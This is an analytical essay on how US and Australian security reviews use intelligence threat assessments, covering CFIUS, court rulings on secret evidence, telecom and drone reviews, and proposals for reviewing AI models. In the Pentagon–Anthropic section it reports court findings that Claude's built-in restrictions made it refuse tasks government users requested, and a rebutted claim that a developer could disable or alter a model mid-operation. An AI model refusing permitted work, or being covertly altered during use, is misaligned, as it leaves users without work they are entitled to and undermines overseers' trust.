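The 2018 act also added the clause on objectivity, which requires the committee's processes to let the DNI follow the intelligence community's own analytic standards. This protects the DNI from pressure by the committee, but it does not protect analysts from pressure by the DNI. The clause also names nobody to judge whether the committee has complied.

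In 2025, Tulsi Gabbard removed the National Intelligence Council's two leaders after the council's finding on Venezuela. The council was responsible for CFIUS's threat assessments in 2006, and the same dismissals then would have removed the people who oversaw them. The 2022 directive gives the work to the ISG instead. That puts some distance between the dismissals and CFIUS, though analysts in the ISG would have heard about them and worked for the same director.

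The council may still have a smaller role. The annual report for 2025 lists it among the bodies that contributed to the chapter on critical technology. This is weak evidence, because the list may have been copied from an older report. It also includes the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, which became part of a new center in 2014.

Staff cuts could affect the investment reviews more directly. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that ODNI would shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. She called the office "bloated and inefficient" and accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and of using intelligence as a political weapon. There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, since ODNI mainly coordinates. Most of the people who know about a given buyer work at other agencies, which would keep collecting and analyzing intelligence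 without ODNI.

The weakness for CFIUS in that case is that everything passes through one unit. If the ISG lost many of its staff, full analyses would probably be less thorough or arrive later. The DNI could also send basic threat information more often, and might agree with the committee on wider criteria for doing so. Outsiders would not notice any of this. CFIUS's annual report mentions "considerable staffing shortages" at member agencies during the funding lapses, but not the cuts at ODNI. The committee's own timing did not slip in 2025, which is mildly reassuring about speed but is little evidence of quality.

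The law firm Proskauer raises a related concern about the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy. In January 2025 the administration sidelined about 160 career officials on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, and dismissed many more people that spring. Proskauer argues that this scattered the staff needed for coordination just as CFIUS was building a faster process for investors it knows well. Although these losses were at the White House rather than ODNI, they could leave fewer people to notice when departments and intelligence agencies disagree about a deal.

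No slanted CFIUS assessment has come to light since these changes. This is weaker evidence that the assessments are honest than it would be in a more open process, because they stay secret and a slanted one is less likely to be found out. Secrecy also makes an honest assessment of a company's buyer less likely to embarrass anyone, whereas the finding on Venezuela caused trouble because it contradicted a public claim by the administration. The temptation to slant an assessment would be greatest with a large investment that the White House had already welcomed.

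The duty to incorporate the agencies' views may protect the analysis better than the clause on objectivity does. A director who wanted a milder account of Marrow Bay's buyer would have to leave out or play down what the FBI or the NSA contributed, and officials at those agencies would know. Two committees of Congress would receive the analysis. The protection is incomplete, because the law does not require the DNI to record dissent and the heads of the other agencies also serve under the President. It would be weaker for a deal on which the DNI sent only basic threat information, since neither the duty to include other agencies' views nor the delivery to Congress would apply.

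## 2014 to 2026: secret evidence in court

A foreign buyer normally cannot read the DNI's threat assessment of it, even when the President blocks the deal. Since 2014, the buyer has had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind such an order, at least once it owns the business. That right comes from a case about wind farms in Oregon, and judges have since applied the same rule to other national security decisions. No court has ordered CFIUS to hand over the classified evidence.

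### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

Ralls Corporation was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, both executives of the Sany Group, which makes heavy machinery and wind turbines. In March 2012 it bought four small companies with the rights to build wind farms in north-central Oregon, where it planned to install Sany turbines. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls did not notify CFIUS until June, after it had completed the purchase.

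In July the committee ordered Ralls to stop building and keep off the sites. On September 28 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies within 90 days. He cited credible evidence that Ralls might act against national security, but neither he nor the committee told Ralls what the evidence was. Ralls pointed out that other foreign-made turbines already stood in the area. This was a good answer if officials were worried about turbines in the flight paths, but it didn't address the possibility that people would use the sites for surveillance.

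Ralls sued. The district court dismissed its claims against the committee's order as moot because the President's order had replaced it (McCusker 2025, *CFIUS Gone Wild*). The court later rejected Ralls's claim that the government had denied it due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

In July 2014 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) reversed that decision. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for the court, held that judges could still review whether Ralls had received a fair procedure. Ralls had property at stake because it came to own the four companies when the sale closed. The government argued that Ralls had accepted the risk of losing them by buying first and filing later, but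 the court did not accept that Ralls gave up its constitutional rights by doing so.

Ralls had already sent documents to the committee and met its officials. The court thought this inadequate because Ralls had not known which concerns to address. It ruled that, before the President acted, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence.

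In the hypothetical Marrow Bay case, this rule might let the foreign engineering group learn that the committee was worried about its largest shareholder, a government fund named in public filings. The group would not learn that an informant had described the earlier handover of designs, so it would not know to offer an innocent explanation if there was one.

After the ruling, the government had to give Ralls the unclassified material and consider the company's reply. The two sides settled in 2015. No court overturned the President's order or decided whether the wind farms had threatened national security.

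### Judicial review since 2018

In the 2018 act, Congress rewrote the rules on lawsuits, which are now in 50 U.S.C. § 4565(e). Courts still may not review the President's decision to suspend or forbid a deal, or the findings behind it. Anyone challenging any other action or finding under the CFIUS law must file directly in the D.C. Circuit. An appeals court normally works from the government's written record and hears no witnesses, so a company has little chance to question whoever wrote an assessment.

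If the judges decide that they need classified or otherwise protected information from the record, the government submits it *ex parte* (without the other side) and *in camera* (in private), and the court keeps it under seal. Any classified part of the DNI's analysis would reach the court this way. The act also makes some protections in the law on foreign intelligence surveillance unavailable in CFIUS lawsuits. In other cases, those protections require the government to tell people when it plans to use evidence from such surveillance against them, and allow them to ask a judge to exclude it.

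McCusker argues that suing the committee is hardly ever worthwhile. If a company challenges the committee's terms, the committee can send the deal to the President, whose decision courts cannot review. That is mostly right, although a company can still argue, as Ralls did, that the procedure was unfair.

### TikTok and U.S. Steel

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit. The government defended it with statements from officials at ODNI, the FBI and the Justice Department, blacking out parts of the public versions and offering the full text to the judges alone. TikTok objected and asked the court to appoint a special master, an independent person to help manage the secret material.

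The court upheld the law that December using only the public record, so it did not have to decide how to handle the classified evidence. The judges accepted the government's prediction that China might make TikTok manipulate content in the United States, even though the government had acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had done so. The Supreme Court also disregarded the classified evidence when it upheld the law in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

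The challenge over U.S. Steel concerned the President's motives. In 2024 CFIUS reviewed a bid for the company by Japan's Nippon Steel. President Joe Biden said in March, well before the review ended, that U.S. Steel should stay American-owned. The committee could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. The two companies asked the D.C. Circuit for a new review, arguing that Biden had made up his mind in advance to please the steelworkers' union leaders and that this had made the first review a sham.

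The public argument was mostly about whether a Japanese owner would let American steelmaking shrink, and had little to do with hostile intent, the usual subject of a threat assessment. McCusker notes that the government published very little on why the deal was dangerous, while the political advantages of blocking it were obvious. That complaint is fair, but it does not prove that politics decided the case. President Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and allowed the deal in June with conditions, so the court never ruled on the companies' claims.

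### When the public evidence is too thin

The judges in the TikTok case could ignore the secret evidence because they found the public evidence sufficient. Three cases from August 2026 show that courts cannot always do this. All three concern a list of "Chinese military companies" that the Pentagon must publish each year. Companies on the list lose access to certain government contracts.

The drone maker DJI received a report explaining why it was listed, but the Pentagon had blacked out the entire explanation for one of the two necessary findings, that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The government gave the full report to the trial judge, who decided there was no need to read it and ruled against DJI on the public record. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, reversed the ruling on that finding and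 returned the case to the lower court. If a judge there considers the redacted explanation, DJI will have to answer an argument it has not seen.

DJI lost its due process claim because it had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, but it still led the world drone market. Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars and had argued that the listing damaged its reputation and disqualified it from government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court cited Ralls and held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before listing it. The Pentagon objected that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. The court wanted specific reasons to think Hesai would do this, since it was already on the list when the Pentagon relisted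 it.

In the other case, a judge temporarily blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec after finding factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A company with access to the reasons can point out such errors, which a judge reading secret evidence alone might not notice.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, developer of the Claude AI models, shows what can go wrong without an independent threat assessment. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

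On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company and that the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. The department made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The case concerned a law against sabotage by an "adversary". The government filed its whole record in public. Its case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The department's own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence instead.

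Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on the department's systems. The government did not rebut this evidence and stopped relying on Michael's warning. Citing Ralls, Lin wrote that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if the department had given it notice. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

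CFIUS does not let officials with a stake in the outcome write the threat assessment. In this case, a negotiator wrote it and got a basic fact wrong. An intelligence analyst might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to want the false claim to be true.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruling two to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers manipulation by "any person", which is broader than sabotage by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

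Lin had given the same events much less weight. She found that the refusals in the record before her came from a health agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found that the company's chief executive had told the department he did not object to the military use in question.

The majority in Washington found the procedure sufficient because the department told Anthropic its reasons promptly after excluding it and then let the company respond. The law allows the explanation to come after the exclusion when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority rejected the speech claim because it concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

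Judge Henderson, who had written the Ralls opinion, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that her dissent was based on the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

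The two laws are worded differently, which explains much of the disagreement over what counts as a risk, but the disagreement over procedure is harder to explain. Within six weeks, the same appeals court decided that a Chinese sensor maker should have had a hearing before the Pentagon acted, and that an American AI company could wait until afterward. Urgency could justify the difference, but Lin found no urgency under the other law, and the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude.

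Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower meaning. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse's article appeared on November 20.

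### What a developer has at stake

Ralls was in a strong position because it already owned the wind farm companies. A buyer that waits for clearance has less to lose. An AI developer applying for its first license may be more like that buyer, since due process protects only liberty and property that a person already has or is entitled to. A developer that met the stated conditions for a license would have a good claim to a fair procedure if the law required officials to grant one, but a weaker claim if the law left the choice entirely to them. If officials revoked a license after the developer had built a business on the model, its position would be closer to that of Ralls.

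Speech also matters more in AI licensing than in foreign investment reviews, where investors seldom have reason to claim that CFIUS is punishing them for their opinions. AI companies campaign for and against regulation, publish rules on how people may use their models, and sell to the same government that would license them. If that government refused a company a license soon after a public dispute with it, the refusal would look like retaliation, whatever the real reason.

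Judges hearing a retaliation claim must examine officials' motives, and the government can win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. A threat assessment written before the dispute by people not involved in it would be useful evidence for an honest government. In Lin's court, the government had only a memo written three days after the President's announcement.

### Deference, summaries and cleared lawyers

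The argument for leaving these judgments to the government is strongest when the evidence comes from spying. Even a summary of the evidence can reveal that an agency has a source inside a foreign ministry, and the company requesting the summary may be owned by that same government. Judges also know less than intelligence agencies about what a foreign state is likely to do, and bear less of the blame if they guess wrong. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. It weighed one company's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

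Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticizes Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do. But it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have heard from Anthropic before designating it.

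The simplest way to give a company more to answer is to provide an unclassified summary of the secret evidence. The government can also let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence itself. In *Al Haramain*, a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered both options. The court still upheld the charity's designation as a supporter of terrorism because it found that neither option would have changed the result. But it also held that the Treasury had needed a warrant to freeze the assets.

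Lawyers depend on the government for the clearances they need to see secret evidence. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held at the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers later signed Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A judge struck down the order in May 2025, but a company might reasonably worry about hiring a lawyer whose clearance could be suspended by the government, its opponent in the case.

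Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in closed hearings. They can challenge weak evidence and argue that the government is keeping too much secret. But after reading the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. A special advocate for Marrow Bay's buyer could question the informant's reliability, but could not ask the buyer why it had handed over the designs. In some cases involving terrorism suspects, British judges have partly addressed this problem by requiring the government to tell the suspect enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

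AI licensing could use the division between threat and vulnerability as a practical way to decide which evidence to withhold from the developer. Intelligence about a foreign spy service or a terrorist group may have to stay secret, and a special advocate could test it. Before they decide, officials should show the developer their claims about how the model works or how it is protected, with any secret source removed. Much of that information comes from the developer, and its engineers are the people most likely to spot a mistake. Some developers could receive even classified technical findings. Anthropic, for example, already held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A small or foreign-owned developer probably would not have a clearance and would need the unclassified version.

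## 2019 to 2026: threat assessments in other security reviews

A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a civilian regulator, before it can carry calls or data between the United States and other countries. Since 2020, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has had to write a threat assessment for every application that a committee of security officials reviews. Telecommunications is a closer model for AI than foreign investment, where filing is mostly voluntary, because a licensing law would also require AI developers to get a license before they start.

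### Telecommunications licenses

The FCC has asked other departments about the security risks of foreign-owned applicants for nearly 30 years. For most of that time, this review was an informal process with no deadline, known as Team Telecom. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for a license in 2011. The departments consulted the intelligence community and recommended denial in 2018, the first time they had done so on national security and law enforcement grounds, and the FCC (2019) refused the license the following May. The law firm HWG (2020) counted the lack of a timely threat assessment among the defects of the informal process.

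*Executive Order 13913* (2020) turned Team Telecom into a formal committee. The Attorney General chairs it, and the other members are the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The FCC refers an application to the committee, which then questions the company. Once the Attorney General decides the answers are complete, the committee has 120 days for a first review. It can take another 90 days if its standard conditions would not deal with the risk.

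The DNI's assessment is due 30 days after the answers are complete, or 30 days after the Attorney General asks for it, whichever comes first. This leaves the committee at least 90 days of the first review to use it, compared with 15 at CFIUS. The committee can also reopen an existing license by majority vote, and the DNI must then assess the threat from letting the company keep it.

The order takes most of the DNI's other duties from the investment law but leaves out the duty to identify gaps in the intelligence. It also has no provision for a short summary when the DNI has recently analyzed the same company.

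As at CFIUS, the DNI has no vote, but the role is less separate from policy because the DNI is one of the committee's advisers, along with officials such as the Treasury secretary and the US Trade Representative. When the committee plans to recommend a denial, a revocation or unusual conditions, the advisers have 21 days to say whether they oppose it. The committee does not have to consult them before it clears an application or recommends only standard conditions.

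A director could therefore formally object that the committee was too strict, but not that it had cleared a dangerous company. This rule makes sense for the Trade Representative, who might worry about harm to commerce, but it seems backwards for the official who wrote the threat assessment.

### A denial in 2026

Digitalsystem Technology, a California company 70 percent owned by a Chinese citizen, applied for a license in March 2024. The FCC referred the application to the committee that June. According to the FCC's *Non Streamlined International Applications/Petitions Accepted For Filing* (2025), the committee did not give notice until December 10, 2025 that it needed the second, 90-day assessment. The committee recommended denial in April 2026, and the FCC denied the license on June 30, 27 months after the company applied.

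The time limits did little to prevent this, because the 120 days begin only when the Attorney General is satisfied with the answers. The committee complained that Digitalsystem's answers were "conflicting, incomplete, and/or misleading". A deadline for the DNI doesn't guarantee a quick decision if another official decides when the review period begins.

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) cites the threat assessment in a footnote, which describes the DNI's duty to write one but not the DNI's conclusions. The FCC's published reasons were that Chinese law could compel the owner to help China's intelligence services, that the company's partners and plans made this more dangerous, and that officials could not trust the company to follow any conditions.

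Digitalsystem could read the unclassified case against it and reply. It argued that citizenship alone had never disqualified an applicant. It offered to bar remote access from mainland China, accept an independent security chief, and report any foreign government's request for customer data within 15 days. The FCC responded that it had not treated citizenship as disqualifying by itself, and that conditions work only with a company that tells the truth. The next 45 paragraphs of the order are classified and left blank in the public version.

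The FCC wrote that it would have denied the license even without the classified evidence. It had taken the same position in its *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), which ended the licenses of China Telecom's American subsidiary. The classified evidence in that case included material from foreign intelligence surveillance. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation, noting that the FCC had consistently justified it on the unclassified record alone.

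This is a sensible way to use secret evidence, because the company can answer everything the decision officially depends on. But it works only when the public evidence is strong enough, as DJI's challenge to its Pentagon listing showed. As at CFIUS, outsiders cannot tell whether the DNI's assessment changed anything. It might, for example, have guided the committee's questions to Digitalsystem from the start.

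### Technology supply chains

The White House's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Executive Order 13873, 2019) covers far more companies. It lets the Secretary of Commerce forbid Americans to buy or use technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The DNI could not realistically write a separate assessment of every foreign router, app and camera sold in the United States.

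Instead, the order requires a standing assessment of the whole field. The DNI had 40 days to produce the first one and must renew it at least once a year. It goes to the President, the Secretary of Commerce and other agency heads as appropriate. The Secretary of Homeland Security writes a separate annual assessment of which products are most vulnerable and would do the most damage if an adversary exploited them. The order keeps the division between threat, vulnerability and consequence, but applies it to an industry. It does not say what happens if either assessment is late.

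Commerce still has to decide which transactions or products to forbid, and its rules allow but do not require the secretary to consider the DNI's assessments. In June 2024, five years after the DNI's first assessment was due, Commerce issued its first ban on a particular company under the order, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it used the same powers to restrict Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars. A standing assessment suits such a rule because the government's argument is about a whole class of products.

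### Case-specific and standing assessments

The difference matters most when the danger depends on facts about one company. In the hypothetical Marrow Bay deal, a standing assessment might include a warning that the buyer's home government uses engineering firms to collect submarine technology. It probably would not cover the buyer's government shareholder or the buyer's earlier handover of designs. An official with only the general warning might block an honest company from the same country.

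Besides saving work, standing assessments give analysts less reason to slant their findings for or against an applicant, because analysts write them before anyone knows which company will apply next. They may also be easier to publish, since they need not reveal how an agency learned something about one firm. Team Telecom's *Recommendation of the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, which opposed a new undersea cable to Cuba, quoted a 2020 National Intelligence Council assessment of spying by authoritarian governments. ODNI had declassified that assessment in October 2022.

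In practice, officials combine existing analysis with new findings. In its case against Digitalsystem, the committee drew heavily on the public version of a Justice Department declaration in the TikTok lawsuit for its account of Chinese law. Only the findings about Digitalsystem's owners, partners and answers were new. If the committee had to start from nothing each time, its analysts would spend much of their 30 days repeating earlier work.

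A standing assessment goes out of date, as does a CFIUS analysis reused for a second deal. An annual assessment could badly understate the threat from groups that have just gained access to a new tool. The order lets the DNI report more often than once a year but does not name any event that would require an early update.

### The drone deadline

For drones, Congress decided in advance what would happen if no agency finished the assessment. Section 1709 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, which became law on December 23, 2024, gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments, ODNI, the NSA and the FBI a year to determine whether equipment from two Chinese manufacturers, DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. Any one of these agencies could make the determination, but if none did, the FCC had to add the equipment to its Covered List. New equipment on that list cannot get the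 FCC authorization it needs to be sold in the United States.

DJI wrote to the agencies during 2025 asking them to begin, but it could not compel them to. The law did not assign the work to any one agency, so each could leave it to the other four, and an official who favored a ban could get one by doing nothing.

On December 22, 2025, one day before the one-year period ended, the FCC listed the equipment named in section 1709. It also listed all drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country, based on a separate national security determination. The updated list from the FCC (2026) does not record whether any agency had completed an assessment of DJI or Autel. The separate determination covered foreign drones in general, including those made in allied countries, so it does not show what intelligence agencies knew about either company.

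The FCC soon began making exceptions, and by June 2026 it had updated the entry three times. It exempted drones on a Pentagon list of approved models and drones with enough American content, both until January 2027, and later exempted foreign-made toy drones. The Pentagon and Homeland Security can also approve individual devices. Officials were now separating risky products from harmless ones after the ban had already shut manufacturers out of the market for new models. In March 2026 the FCC took the same approach to routers, listing all foreign-made models unless one of the two departments approved them.

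The deadline forced a decision, which the old Team Telecom process had failed to do for China Mobile in seven years. But it did not produce a public assessment of the two companies, which the law required. Refusing by default punishes the applicant for the government's delay, while approving by default would reward applicants who stall and might push analysts to sign off on poorly supported assessments. Congress could have reduced the problem by making one agency responsible and requiring it to explain any delay publicly.

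### Design basis threats at nuclear plants

Regulators of nuclear power plants use intelligence to decide how strong an attacker a plant must be able to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this attacker the "design basis threat". Each operator must show that its guards, barriers and computer defenses could protect the reactor against that threat, whether or not anyone is known to be planning an attack.

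The public rule describes the attackers in general terms, as well-trained people who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. They may attack from several directions and use vehicle bombs on land or water. The rule also covers cyberattacks. Their exact numbers, weapons and bomb sizes are in restricted documents, which the NRC shares with plant operators' staff who have clearance and need the information. Operators therefore see the specification they must meet, but generally not the intelligence behind it.

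Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff monitor intelligence from other agencies and recommend changes to the design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against. The commissioners vote on those changes. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the World Trade Center was bombed and an intruder drove into the Three Mile Island plant. It strengthened the design basis threat by order in 2003 and, after Congress told it to, by a new rule in 2007. The old version stays in force until the commissioners adopt a new one, so a late revision doesn't stop a plant from operating, but the plant's defenses may be out of date.

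The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had trouble keeping threat analysis separate from policy. In a 2006 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the NRC's threat analysts had sought the industry's views on a draft and then removed some weapons that the industry had objected to. NRC officials said they had made the changes after further analysis of the intelligence. GAO thought the sequence made it look as though the analysts had considered what plants could afford to defend against. It recommended that another office collect the industry's comments.

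The commissioners can legitimately consider cost in their decision. They have said that the design basis threat should be the largest threat a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. A long-standing rule also excuses plant operators from defending against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because that is the military's job. For much the same reason, the commission's 2007 rule left active defense against aircraft to the military and the aviation authorities.

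That exemption would be a serious problem for AI developers, because foreign governments are among the most likely to steal a valuable model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and outlined compulsory standards for AI developers that include protection against nation-states. A design basis threat could show developers, without exposing a source, what this protection has to withstand, but somebody would have to decide how much of a foreign spy service's effort a private company can be expected to defeat.

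### Australia's security service

In Australia the Treasurer, an elected minister, decides whether a foreign investment may proceed. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, advises on whether a foreign government could use the investment for espionage, sabotage or interference. The Treasurer normally has 30 days to decide and can extend this by up to 90 days. ASIO has no separate statutory deadline, so it has to give its advice before the Treasurer's deadline.

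Raising security concerns late in a deal can waste the work already done on it. In August 2016, Australia's Treasurer, Scott Morrison, cited national security when he blocked a Chinese and a Hong Kong bidder from leasing the Sydney electricity network Ausgrid. The state government had already spent months on the sale.

Since 2021 the Treasurer has also had a "last resort" power to impose new conditions on an approved investment, or force its sale, if a national security risk emerges later. Before using it, the Treasurer must receive and consider advice from an Australian intelligence agency about that risk. Under the American rule on drones, by contrast, the absence of an assessment led to a ban. Australia's version is fairer to a company that has already invested, though it could leave a danger in place if the intelligence agencies were slow.

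| Review | Type of assessment | Deadline | Who decides | What the applicant sees | If the assessment is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telecommunications licenses | Case-specific | 30 days | FCC, on the committee's advice | Unclassified reasons for a proposed denial | No stated consequence |
| US technology supply chains | Standing | 40 days for the first, then at least yearly | Secretary of Commerce | No right under the order to see it | No stated consequence |
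| DJI and Autel drones | Case-specific | One year | Any of five agencies; the FCC lists | The published listing | Automatic listing |
| US nuclear plants | Standing | No fixed date for revision | NRC commissioners | The attacker to defend against | The old version stays in force |
| Australian foreign investment | Case-specific | None of its own | Treasurer | The decision and any conditions | Treasurer can extend the review; no last resort order without advice |

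## 2024 to 2026: intelligence agencies in the review of AI models

No federal law requires a threat assessment before a company releases an AI model. Between 2024 and 2026, two presidents and members of both houses of Congress created or proposed ways for officials to examine the most capable models before release. Several assigned work to intelligence agencies, but none gave the DNI the role the director has at CFIUS, which is to describe the threat and leave the decision to others.

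### The senators' framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers to get a license before releasing the most advanced models. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, applied to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Officials would assess only whether the developer had built in enough protection against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

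The senators did not choose who would issue the licenses. Their first option was a new interagency body similar to CFIUS, and the others were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. Any of them would employ AI scientists and could borrow experts on weapons and cybersecurity from elsewhere in the government.

The senators took the idea of a committee from CFIUS but left out the threat assessment. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, Romney described the aim as preventing "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". The framework gave nobody the task of finding out who these actors were or what they could already do. The borrowed experts would have known some of this, but a chemist who understands nerve agents may not know which groups are trying to make them.

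In December 2024 the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) proposed a new office at Commerce instead of the interagency body. A developer would test its own model with an evaluation the office designed and submit the results. The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release. It would have to explain a ban to the developer, who could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

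The office would coordinate with eight agencies, including the NSA, and each would have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The DNI was not on the list, though the President could add other agencies.

The office would have needed intelligence for at least one task, which was to set a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create one of these dangers without the model. That depends heavily on who the person is. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little to the danger from a government laboratory, but could add a great deal to the danger from a group that has money and no biologist. Intelligence analysts may know which kind of group is more common. The bill would have left the baseline to the head of the office, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

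### Commerce as the main tester

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set up voluntary testing of AI models and made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, AI developers' main contact in the government. The institute would lead unclassified tests of models before release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

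The memorandum required the Energy Department's facilities to be able to run tests that used classified threat information. The Department of Homeland Security would supply such information for classified biological and chemical tests and help interpret the results. Threat information is probably most useful for that interpretation. A test can show that a model gives correct instructions for a difficult step in making a weapon, but somebody who follows terrorist groups would have to say whether that step has ever stopped one of them.

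ODNI worked mainly on theft and sabotage. It had 90 days to help review the intelligence agencies' priorities so that they would better detect foreign spying on American AI companies. It had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It had to continue this work afterward, which made it close to a standing assessment. The memorandum also directed CFIUS to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor inside knowledge of how to build powerful AI.

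Nobody was required to combine ODNI's knowledge of foreign spies with the test results for a particular model. This mattered less than it would under a licensing law, because the institute could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. The developer decided whether to release the model, and it may not have had clearance to read a threat assessment.

### The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409

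The Trump administration gave the NSA the central role in this work, which Commerce had previously held. CBS News reported that President Donald Trump postponed signing an earlier draft of the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared that it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The White House never released that draft.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Commerce, which had led the testing under Biden, now only had to be available for consultation.

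The review begins with a classified set of benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". If a model passes a certain threshold, the NSA director may designate it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The developer can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help the government choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that section 3 does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

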